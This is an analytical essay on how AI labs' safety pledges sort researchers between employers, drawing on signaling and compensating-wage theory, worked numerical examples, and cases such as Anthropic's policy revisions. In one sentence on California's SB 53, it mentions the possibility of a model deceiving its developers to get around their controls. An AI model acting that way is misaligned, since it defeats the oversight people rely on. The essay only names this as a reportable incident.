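# How public safety commitments sort researchers among AI labs, and what that sorting does

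## The labs, their safety pledges and the people they compete to hire

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading ones have all published safety commitments, which are voluntary statements of what they will or will not do to limit the risk from their AI. Some researchers weigh those statements when they choose an employer, and a few have quit when a lab went back on one. Economists call it sorting when people with different values end up at different employers.

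The three labs that matter most here are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and now runs its business through a company that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Google DeepMind is Google's AI research arm, based in London. The labs behind these three are Meta, xAI (now part of the rocket company SpaceX), Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in China. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX in June but warned that the lead could be fleeting.

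### Why a few thousand researchers matter so much

Much of the knowledge of how to train a frontier model is unpublished, and people who have trained one take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. There are probably only a few thousand such people across the leading labs, though no lab publishes a count.

The researchers whom labs compete to hire make decisions that affect very large sums. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock-market prospectus, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, gives a monthly cost of $107,000 per worker, which implies about 5,300 staff and a yearly bill of $6.8 billion. A team that got one per cent more out of the computing power would save $8 billion, more than that yearly bill. The comparison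 is rough, since the purchases presumably run over many years, but it explains why labs bid so high for a few people. Meta's offers to individual researchers in 2025 went far above Anthropic's monthly average of $107,000.

Candidates respond to the money. Aline Lerner, founder of the interview-coaching firm Interviewing.io, told Bloomberg that candidates spend a few thousand dollars on preparation and their salary goes up by $200,000, in remarks that Fortune (2026) repeated. The labs have also grown quickly. In 2023 Anthropic went from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to figures that appear alongside The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*.

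California law also makes it easy for researchers to change labs. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids almost any contract that stops an employee from joining a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a researcher can resign from either and join the other, but may not take trade secrets along. In London, however, courts will enforce a non-compete clause if its scope and length are reasonable.

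Equity complicates this, because labs pay partly in shares that staff typically earn over several years, and those who leave early give up the unearned part. Staff can seldom sell their shares while a company is private. Anthropic filed its public prospectus in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* pointed out that a listing could let employees sell. SpaceX has already listed, and Fortune counted roughly 400 of its current and former employees with stakes worth more than $100 million. Wealth on that scale gives people a reason to stay until they can sell, and afterwards leaves them free to go wherever they like or stop working.

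### Three groups of staff

Discussions of "safety people" at AI labs often fail to distinguish three groups. Safety-team staff work to reduce risk by testing models for dangerous abilities, studying their internal workings, or looking for ways to keep them under human control. Capabilities researchers make models more powerful, and some worry about the consequences. Everyone else, from sales staff to researchers who think the risks are small, chooses an employer for reasons other than safety.

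A researcher counts as safety-minded here if a lab's handling of risk weighs heavily in their choice of employer. This includes capabilities researchers who worry about risk, but not necessarily everyone on a safety team, since some people join one because the technical problems are interesting or because the job was open.

Outsiders cannot count the labs' safety staff well. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades nine labs in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the index, it asked each company how many full-time technical staff its safety teams had. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Only Z.ai gave a number, which was ten or more.

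Worried staff outside the safety teams are even harder to count. One source of evidence is an open letter of October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The Future of Life Institute found the signatures of six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, but none from the leadership of any of the three. Signing meant publicly opposing what their employer is trying to build, so fifteen is a minimum for the number who worry, and the true number is probably much higher. Some of the fifteen may work on safety teams.

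### Four kinds of safety commitment

Governments have collected joint pledges from groups of companies. In July 2023 seven firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more firms joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues list the promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reporting publicly on limitations. The firms said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The White House attached no penalty and set up no monitoring. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies went further and agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. A company can ignore a joint pledge even though it cannot rewrite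 the text alone. Z.ai and Mistral both signed in Seoul, and the Future of Life Institute found that neither had published a framework two years later.

A lab's own risk framework is more detailed, and the lab can change it. Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which covers catastrophic risks, on 19 September 2023. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026, five of them from 2026. The February 2026 rewrite dropped an unconditional pledge to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards were not in place. The chief executive and the staff member responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

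That trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mowshowitz reads the same document as letting the founders and employees, voting together, overrule the trust. Staff may report a breach of the RSP anonymously. Anthropic promises to investigate and to protect whoever reported it, and to tell the board if the report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. Anthropic can choose whether to tell the public. About once a year, it commissions an outside firm to review its compliance with the main procedures.

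Promises of resources are easier to check, because they come with an amount and sometimes a date. On 24 March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion within twelve months, the first part of a $25 billion commitment. Both sums cover health research as well as what OpenAI calls AI resilience, so neither is for safety alone. The Foundation's board can change the plan, and nine of its eleven members also sit on the board of the for-profit company, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website. Outsiders have no obvious way to enforce the promise, and OpenAI did not keep its 2023 promise to give a safety team a fifth of its computing power.

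A different OpenAI promise shows how an outside party can help hold a lab to its word. In October 2025 the company signed a memorandum with California's attorney general as a condition of its restructuring. One clause gave the OpenAI Foundation a year to appoint a director who did not also sit on the company's board. The Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum.

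Usage limits restrict what customers may do with a model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once barred military applications, but the Future of Life Institute records that all four reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 it refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use and lost the contract, so this is one of the few pledges with a known cost. Interviewers later asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a strike that had reportedly killed around 120 children. He did not know how the military had used the company's system, but maintained that no limit had been crossed because a human had made the final decision. A lab can change its usage rules at any time, and it can cut off customers it finds breaking them.

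### How fully labs keep their pledges

Three recent assessments of the labs measured different things. Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that companies had kept their promises to the White House. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the text of the frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. The Future of Life Institute asked outside experts to grade each lab's policies and conduct together.

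| Assessment | Subject | Method | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | White House pledges, 16 companies | 30 yes-or-no indicators; companies' own public documents to the end of 2024 | OpenAI, 83% | Mean 54% | Apple, 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 published frameworks | 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power | Anthropic, 34% | Median 18% | Cohere, 8% |
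| Future of Life Institute | Nine labs, evidence to June 2026 | 37 indicators; grades from seven reviewers | Anthropic, C+ | Median D- | Mistral, F |

Wang and colleagues gave a zero wherever they found no public documentation, and the companies had mostly not promised to document anything, so none of these numbers measures how often companies kept their promises. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Some may have weak security, but a company with good security also has reasons not to describe it, and some of the eleven hardly build models at all.

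Anthropic's 34% is a score for the wording of its framework before the 2026 rewrite. Stelling and colleagues did not test whether any company followed its framework, and they found that the frameworks are often too loose for anyone to tell. Most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as large as pausing development, and it is unclear who has the final say. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The standard is demanding because it comes from industries with decades of practice, but a company that copied the best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%.

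The Future of Life Institute comes closest to judging the labs' conduct, and its findings suggest that reading policies is a poor way to choose an employer. Its report calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", citing Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, whose reassuring public statements diverged from their commercial conduct and lobbying. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the grading method penalises models whose weights anyone can download. Readers can still check the changes to the pause pledges without relying on the institute's grades, because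 the old and new texts are public.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from the labs. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had fully implemented its safety framework, but the institute's entry for the company lists implementation as in progress.

### What has become law

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from rules for sentencing software to the labs' voluntary commitments. Rost judged the labs' commitments the weakest in design, but also the mechanism that actually operates for the most capable systems. These are one analyst's ratings. Since 2025, legislators have given the commitments some legal backing.

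California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a risk framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues caution that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a model deceiving its developers, outside a test, to get around their controls. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours, and both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

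Signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice is one way for a company to show that it complies with the binding AI Act. Signatories must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

These rules mostly cover disclosure. Under SB 53, the lab writes the framework that the state holds it to. That framework is not necessarily the document that researchers argue about. Anthropic, for example, calls its RSP voluntary and addresses SB 53's definitions and thresholds in separate compliance documents. Promises of money or computing power, and limits on military use, are almost entirely outside these laws.

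For most pledges, then, the main penalty for breaking one is a damaged reputation, which makes hiring harder. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public assessment particularly when reputation affects whom they can recruit. The strength of this check depends on three questions. The first is whether researchers can predict a lab's behavior from its pledge, since a sincere lab and an insincere one can publish the same words. The second is whether pledges lead many researchers to change labs, given the pay and shares described above. The third is whether the industry becomes safer if safety-minded researchers gather at the lab with the best promises, or whether this leaves the other labs with fewer people inclined to object.

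## When a safety pledge tells a researcher something

A researcher choosing between two labs cannot know how either would behave if safety became expensive. Each lab knows more about its own intentions than the candidate does, and each wants to hire. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in cases where the candidate knows more than the employer.

### Signals, cheap talk and screening

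Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can tell productive applicants from less productive ones before hiring them. Spence defined a signal as an observable characteristic that the applicant can change, such as education, and an index as one that the applicant cannot change, such as age. A signal separates the two groups only if productive applicants can acquire it with less money, time or effort. Otherwise everyone acquires the same amount of it and the employer learns nothing from it.

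In Spence's numerical example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Education level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a cut-off y\*, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers skip education if 1 > 2 − y\*, and the more productive ones acquire it if 2 − y\*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when the cut-off lies between 1 and 2. Each new round of hiring then confirms the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive.

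Spence noted that applicants also know too little about employers, but left that problem aside. His model can be applied to it by having the lab send the signal and the researcher read it. A sincere lab wants to limit risk even if that slows its growth, while an insincere lab only wants to look sincere. A pledge is a signal if it burdens a sincere lab less than an insincere one. Unlike Spence's job-seekers, labs are few and hire constantly, so they have a reason to build a reputation for keeping their word. A lab's past conduct is an index, since nobody can change it now.

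Cheap talk can be informative even though it is as easy for the insincere as for the sincere. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a company with a demanding job and an easy one, and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If the easy job would bore an able Sally and the demanding one would overwhelm a less able Sally, she has no reason to lie and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays more and the company cannot monitor performance well, Sally wants that job whatever her ability, so the company learns nothing from what she says. A safety pledge that any lab could make just as easily is uninformative for the same reason when every lab wants the same researchers.

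*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses communication between an informed side and an uninformed side whose interests partly coincide. The informed side reveals only a rough range that contains the truth, and the range widens as their interests diverge. Labs and candidates share some interests, since a lab gains little from a recruit who publicly resigns within a year. A candidate might therefore learn from a lab's statements that it takes catastrophic risk more seriously than a lab that never mentions the subject, but not whether it would ever pause.

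A binding commitment changes what a lab will later want or be able to do, so the lab's sincerity matters less. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models developers who can promise one another to work safely. The promise takes effect only if all of them agree. A developer that promises and then cuts corners faces punishment from the rival that kept its word or from an outside institution, while one that refuses to promise can cut corners unpunished. Most lab pledges are not made to a rival that promises the same in return, and no institution punishes a breach, so they fall somewhere between cheap talk and a binding commitment.

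A lab cannot see which applicants care about risk, but it can screen them by offering terms that lead them to sort themselves. Suppose an applicant who is indifferent to safety expects $10 million in shares, and there is a 20% chance of a pause that would halve their value. The pledge costs this applicant $1 million on average, and some people in that position will go elsewhere. An applicant who would want the lab to pause has a reason to accept the loss. This screening works only if applicants believe the lab might pause. Spence observed in a footnote that when some kinds of applicant select themselves out of a market, employers there never get evidence that could correct their beliefs. Researchers who never apply to labs without a pledge can likewise miss evidence that would correct their beliefs about those labs.

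### A worked example

Suppose a pledge to pause brings a lab $1 billion through better hiring, and there is a 20% chance that events will trigger the pause clause. If they do, pausing would cost an insincere lab $10 billion in lost business. It would cost a sincere lab only $2 billion, because that lab also values avoiding the risk, which offsets most of the loss.

If neither lab can get out of the pledge, its expected cost is 0.2 × $2 billion = $0.4 billion for the sincere lab and 0.2 × $10 billion = $2 billion for the insincere one. The sincere lab signs because it still gains $0.6 billion overall, while the insincere lab doesn't sign because it would lose $1 billion. A researcher who sees the pledge can therefore conclude that the lab is sincere.

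Now suppose a lab can rewrite the pledge at a reputational cost of $1 billion. The insincere lab would choose that over a cost of $10 billion, so its expected cost falls to $0.2 billion, and both labs sign. If rewriting also costs the sincere lab $1 billion, it too would rather rewrite than lose $2 billion by pausing.

When the clause triggers, the insincere lab loses either the reputational cost or $10 billion, whichever is smaller. It refuses to sign only if 0.2 times the reputational cost is more than the $1 billion hiring gain, which requires a reputational cost above $5 billion.

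| Reputational cost of rewriting | Sincere lab | Insincere lab | What a researcher learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $2 billion | Signs, would rewrite | Signs, would rewrite | Nothing |
| $2 billion to $5 billion | Signs, would pause | Signs, would rewrite | Nothing until the clause triggers |
| Above $5 billion | Signs, would pause | Does not sign | That a lab with a pledge is sincere |

The $5 billion threshold is the $1 billion hiring gain divided by the 20% probability that the clause triggers. A pledge is easier to fake when the trigger is less likely. At a probability of 5%, even a pledge with no escape would cost the insincere lab only $0.5 billion on average, which is less than the hiring gain, so it would sign. A larger hiring gain has the same effect. If the gain were $3 billion, the insincere lab would sign a pledge with no escape even at 20%. Researchers can therefore infer less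 from a pledge when they reward pledges more.

Rewriting the pledge must also cost a lab more than the hiring advantage the pledge gave it. If an insincere lab would lose only that $1 billion by rewriting, it gains $1 billion for certain and gives it back one time in five. The cost would reach $5 billion only if existing staff left, or if customers and regulators reacted.

These figures are invented, and a candidate cannot observe the real ones. Even the probability that a commitment will be triggered is hard to estimate from outside the lab. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger once saw a substantial chance that the company's commitments would force it to pause. The critic Oliver Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. The market price was near zero by April 2026, but Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment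 by then, so the price partly reflected how easily the company could rewrite its commitments.

### The first application to AI labs

In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner brought the idea of costly signals into the debate about AI labs with *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They wrote it for policymakers who might misread a rival's intentions, not for job-seekers. CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if the sender doesn't follow through.

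The four mechanisms in the report come from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a 2021 article by the political scientist Kai Quek:

- Tying hands means making a public promise that is costly to break.
- Sunk costs are costs that the sender pays at the start, whatever it does later.
- Installment costs fall due later, again whatever the sender does.
- Reducible costs are costs that the sender pays up front but can partly recover, depending on its conduct.

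A pause pledge ties a lab's hands because breaking it would bring a loss, which is R in the worked example. Sunk and installment costs don't change a lab's later incentives, so a researcher can learn from them only if sincere labs are more willing than insincere ones to bear them.

One of the report's three case studies compared two decisions by AI companies. OpenAI published a "system card" describing the risks of its GPT-4 model. Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but held it back until another company had released a similar product. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner counted the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost and thought the delay made its safety commitment more credible. They were less impressed by OpenAI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* recounts that they criticised the hype around ChatGPT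 and the "race to the bottom" on safety it may have started.

Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. According to Futurism, citing the New York Times, chief executive Sam Altman reprimanded her in an email and wrote that the paper put OpenAI at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation. Altman evidently thought an unfavourable comparison could hurt the company, though he was worried about a regulator's reaction.

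Anthropic's delay was a weaker signal than the report suggests. Anthropic was a young company with no chatbot business to protect, and it stood to benefit from a reputation for caution. Few outsiders could observe the delay as it happened, so the public had to rely largely on the company's later account of its reasons. But ChatGPT's success showed how much the first company to release a chatbot stood to gain, and a lab that cared only about growth would probably have tried to be first.

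A few months before CSET's report, *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) had questioned the focus on promises. It argues that organisations also give off "natural" signals through their ordinary work, and that trustworthiness may be easier to assess from these than from explicit commitments. One of its tests for a signal is fakeability, or how easily an organisation can send the signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate.

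Work since then has concentrated on governments. Daniels discussed President Biden's executive order on AI in CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023), an op-ed for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They conclude that sunk costs would not help, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from appearing restrained and would incur them too. The same reasoning applies to a large safety team, which an insincere lab will also fund if the team attracts enough recruits.

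Patell and Guest also describe two ways a promise can weaken over time. The people who made it may leave or change their minds, and the gains from breaking it may grow. Suppose in the worked example that rewriting the pledge costs $6 billion, enough to keep the insincere lab from signing. If the sincere lab's business then grows until a pause would cost it $8 billion, it will rewrite the pledge rather than pause. A researcher who joined because of the pledge would have been right that the lab was sincere but wrong about what it would do.

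Patell and Guest propose escrow as one remedy, in which a lab hands over assets and forfeits them if it breaks its promise. A lab that would otherwise lose only $1 billion in reputation could pass the test by placing a little over $4 billion in escrow. They admit that such arrangements have little precedent.

### Applying the test to what labs do

Anthropic can revise its RSP. In its original form, the RSP was what Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, calls an if-then commitment, which requires specified safeguards if a model reaches a given level of danger. Candidates can learn from such a text only to the extent that the lab would lose something by rewriting it, whatever the lab's staff say about its binding force. Even before the 2026 rewrite, a clause that Mowshowitz quotes let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without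 equivalent protection. The company would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

Anthropic continued to use the policy as reassurance after the rewrite. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that the company cited the RSP in its defence when a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives".

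A dated, checkable promise makes a breach easier to notice. If outsiders catch only half of all breaches, the expected reputational cost halves, and R in the worked example has to exceed $10 billion instead of $5 billion. Vague scope also lowers the expected cost. Wang and colleagues record that the July 2023 White House pledges covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, a threshold that companies could dispute. But a promise that is easy to check can also be easy to keep. The OpenAI Foundation met its deadline for appointing an independent director, which an insincere lab could also have done.

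Outside audits can check conduct that the public cannot see. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the new RSP partly by telling critics that it brought far more verifiable transparency, with third parties involved. The policy now has separate rules for choosing reviewers, giving them access and redacting published reports. The details of these rules matter because a lab can pass easily if it picks a friendly reviewer or removes the worst findings. Even a rigorous audit mainly shows whether a lab followed its own rules, which may be undemanding.

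Forgone revenue is harder to fake. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) reports that Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and that downloads of Claude rose. That sum is about 0.15% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says the company had on hand by October, and the new users may have offset some of the loss. A lab that was only keeping up appearances might have accepted that bargain. But the Pentagon had also threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could have cost it much more business, and an insincere lab would probably have settled. The refusal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic meant its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but much weaker evidence that it would pause development.

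Delaying a release also gives up revenue, but a lab can have reasons other than safety to wait. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic published a 244-page system card in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. Anthropic judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous and gave access only to selected technology partners, so that defenders could prepare. An insincere lab might have done the same to avoid blame for an attack, and the announcement advertised how capable the model was. Candidates would learn more from a delay that helped a competitor and brought the lab no publicity.

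Public statements carry more risk for a company when the law punishes false ones. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic's prospectus warns its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The news site The State of AI contrasts this disclosure with the previous five years, when such warnings carried little risk for Anthropic and helped its brand. But investors can sue over a risk that a prospectus omits, which gives companies a reason to list every conceivable one, so a warning of this kind reveals little about what a lab would sacrifice for safety.

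Mowshowitz found another passage in the prospectus more telling. He thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he reads the document as ruling out a unilateral slowdown, although the company announced a delay to its own next training run in November. Investors want to hear that safety will not cost much, while safety-minded recruits want to hear that the lab will pay for it. A candidate can compare what a lab tells investors with what it tells recruits.

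### Whether pledges are aimed at a lab's own staff

Keeping current researchers may matter more to a lab than recruiting new ones, because those who leave can take what they know to a competitor. Sceptics argue that a lab with many safety-minded employees must look safety-minded to keep them, whether or not its leaders share their concerns. If so, a researcher could infer from the lab's pledges that it employs such people, but not what its leaders intend.

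Suppose that, in the worked example, either lab would also lose existing staff worth $2 billion if it did not sign a pledge. Signing is then worth $3 billion, and the insincere lab will sign even a pledge it cannot escape.

Some anecdotal evidence supports this. Ruben Bloom, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, remembers Anthropic employees justifying their jobs to him by citing the company's commitments. Habryka argues that the RSP gave employees "social license" to work there. Both men are describing private conversations with people they disagreed with. Still, a pledge that helps employees defend their choice of employer is useful to the lab even if no outsider believes it. Fear of resignations may also have strengthened Anthropic's resistance to the Pentagon.

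Yet a lab that needs a pledge to keep its staff risks losing them if it breaks the pledge. If enough would leave, even an insincere lab will comply. In the worked example, such a lab pauses once rewriting the pledge would cost it more than $10 billion. A candidate can then use the pledge to predict the leaders' behavior, though not to judge their motives, and that prediction may be all the candidate needs.

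How much a researcher can learn from a safety pledge depends on whether staff would notice a breach, and they are much better placed to notice one than outsiders are. They can see how much computing power the safety teams receive, whether managers overrule warnings, and whether the standard for a dangerous result moves just before a launch. A lab could deceive the public with only a well-written document, but to deceive thousands of employees for years, it would have to behave in most respects as though the pledge were real. Besides the anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the RSP, Anthropic describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its products and a general forum for safety suggestions. Staff can use these channels to share what they see, but the channels do not oblige managers to act on it.

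If informed, safety-minded people stay at a lab, a candidate can take that as some evidence of good conduct. The evidence is stronger when they would forfeit few unvested shares by leaving. But it is limited because many employees see only their own project, and no one inside can observe a decision that the leadership has yet to face.

This last limit appears in the case of Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and resigned within the year. According to The State of AI, he told the Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. By that account, he had been right about his colleagues' intentions but had less warning of how competition would limit what they could do.

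## Why some researchers trade pay for a lab's purpose

A researcher who believes a lab's safety pledge may accept less money to work there. Economists call this difference in pay a compensating wage differential, a term that also covers the extra pay workers demand for unattractive jobs. If researchers differ in how much they would give up, a lab with a credible pledge can recruit those who care most about safety by paying slightly less than its competitors. Anthropic has a reputation for safety but reportedly pays more than any other lab, so it may no longer be able to select people this way.

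### Compensating wage differentials

Adam Smith noticed that public hangmen earned high wages for work that others found repellent. The modern theory of such wage differences comes from the economist Sherwin Rosen. *Equalizing wage differentials* (Williams 2015), a set of MIT lecture notes, works through the version Rosen published in 1986. In his theory, workers sell their labour to an employer and at the same time buy the features of the job, so they accept lower wages for more pleasant work.

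In the simplest case, jobs are either clean or dirty, and workers are equally productive but differ in how much they mind dirt. Let Z be the least extra pay that would persuade a given worker to take a dirty job, and let Δw be the extra pay that dirty jobs offer. Workers whose Z is below Δw take dirty jobs, and the rest take clean ones. Keeping the workplace clean costs a firm B per worker in lost output, an amount that varies among firms, and a firm does it only if B is less than Δw. The pay gap adjusts until the number of workers willing to do dirty jobs equals the number of dirty jobs on offer. The workers who most dislike dirt then end up at the firms that can remove it most cheaply.

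If safety works like cleanliness, the labs that lose least by being careful will employ the researchers who care most about it. *The Equilibrium Approach to Labor Markets*, an earlier account of the theory, describes such an outcome as an optimal assignment of workers to jobs. It is optimal for the workers and firms, but people outside the market who bear the risks have no say in it.

The pay gap between the two labs equals the largest cut that a researcher who is undecided between them would accept to work at the safer one. Most researchers who chose the safer lab would have accepted a larger cut, so the gap is a poor measure of how much the average researcher there cares about the lab's purpose. Williams uses the term "rent" for the difference between someone's pay and the least they would accept. The average rent is larger when people's preferences vary more.

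Rosen also assumed that workers and firms have perfect information. But researchers can't see in advance how a lab will act once safety becomes expensive, the way a worker can see that a job is dirty. The pay they will give up therefore depends on the conduct they expect, and so on how far they believe the lab's pledge.

### A model of two labs

Suppose 100 equally able researchers must choose between two labs. Each values working at the safer lab, if it really is safer, at between $0 and $1 million a year, with every amount in that range equally common. The safer lab pays $200,000 less.

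If everyone fully believes the safer lab's pledge, the 80 of the 100 researchers who value it at more than $200,000 join that lab. They value the pledge at $600,000 on average, while the 20 who go to the other lab value it at an average of $100,000.

Now suppose the researchers see only a 50% chance that the lab will keep its word, so each values working there half as much. Someone who would have paid $300,000 for a safer employer now expects a benefit worth $150,000, which doesn't make up for the lower salary. The cut-off rises to $400,000, so 60 researchers join, with an average valuation of $700,000. In general, the cut-off is the pay gap divided by the probability that the pledge holds. At a probability of 20%, the cut-off reaches $1 million and nobody joins.

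If the safer lab also pays more, all 100 researchers join and the average falls to $500,000. The pledge no longer sorts them, because they would join for the pay even if they thought the pledge was worthless.

| Pay at the safer lab | Belief in its pledge | Share who join | Average valuation of those who join | Average valuation at the other lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 lower | 100% | 80% | $600,000 | $100,000 |
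| $200,000 lower | 50% | 60% | $700,000 | $200,000 |
| $200,000 lower | 20% | None | – | $500,000 |
| Higher | Any | 100% | $500,000 | – |

A less credible pledge produces a more committed staff because the researchers who care least are the first to go elsewhere, but this assumes that everyone is equally sceptical. People who care more about safety are likely to read a pledge more closely. Suppose those with valuations above $600,000 have found a loophole and see only a 20% chance that the lab will keep its word, while everyone else believes the pledge completely. None of the 40 most concerned researchers will join. The safer lab gets the 40 people with valuations between $200,000 and $600,000, whose average is $400,000, and the other lab ends up with the more safety-minded staff.

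### Matching workers to missions

Purpose can also change how hard people work and how an employer should pay them. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) studies organisations such as schools, hospitals and charities, whose staff often care about the results. In its model, an employer cannot observe a worker's effort, e. The probability that a project succeeds equals e, and the effort lowers the worker's utility by e²/2. If the project succeeds, the worker gets a bonus b and satisfaction worth θ.

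The worker's best choice of effort is e = b + θ, where b is the bonus for success and θ is the satisfaction the worker gets from it, so satisfaction raises effort as much as an equal amount of money. If the worker has no attractive alternative, the employer does best with a bonus of (π − θ)/2, where π is the value of success to the employer, or with no bonus if the worker values success more than the employer does.

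With π = 0.6, for example, an unmotivated worker gets a bonus of 0.3 and the project succeeds 30% of the time. A motivated worker with θ = 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.2 and the project succeeds 40% of the time. Besley and Ghatak therefore expect bonuses and effort to be negatively correlated across mission-driven organisations whose workers have similar alternatives.

Competing offers can raise even a motivated worker's bonus. Let w be the worker's fixed wage and u the value of the best job elsewhere. Once u is high enough, the employer must pay a bonus of √(2(u − w)) − θ to keep the worker. If u − w is 0.125, the motivated worker's bonus rises from 0.2 to 0.3, even though the worker cares about the project as much as before. An unmotivated worker with the same alternative would need 0.5. Besley and Ghatak cite research on American nonprofit hospitals, where top managers' pay became more closely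 tied to economic performance as managed care spread and competition increased. An AI lab faces similar pressure when Meta bids for its researchers, so rising pay there is not in itself a sign that its staff have become less idealistic.

In Besley and Ghatak's model, two missions have equal standing, whereas in the model of two labs, one employer is assumed to be better than the other. Besley and Ghatak's model fits the AI industry in this respect, because a researcher who wants AI to cure diseases as soon as possible also has a mission, as does one who believes that anyone should be able to download a model's weights. Labs with weaker safety pledges can therefore also employ people who would accept less pay to work there.

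An employer can also adjust its mission to suit its workers. In one example, Besley and Ghatak place missions on a line and find that the employer does best by choosing the point halfway between its own ideal and the worker's, which raises effort and reduces the bonus the employer has to pay. This fits the sceptics' view that labs make pledges partly to keep their staff, since a pledge may cost less than matching rival offers.

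The compromise works only if workers expect it to last. If leaders can change the mission after hiring people, they will find it harder to recruit those who care about it, and staff who didn't foresee the change will lose motivation. Besley and Ghatak call this mission drift and see it as a reason to have trustees who safeguard the mission and a leader who believes in it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust resembles such trustees, although its power depends on how often the founders and employees could overrule it. However, close matching makes an organisation harder to change when circumstances do, because its staff agree on the mission.

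Brekke and Nyborg's *Attracting responsible employees* (2008) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about competition. It assumes that workers with strong moral motivation shirk less and prefer to work for socially responsible "green" firms. If effort that employers cannot observe matters enough to productivity, green firms can drive every irresponsible "brown" firm out of business, even when many workers have no moral motivation.

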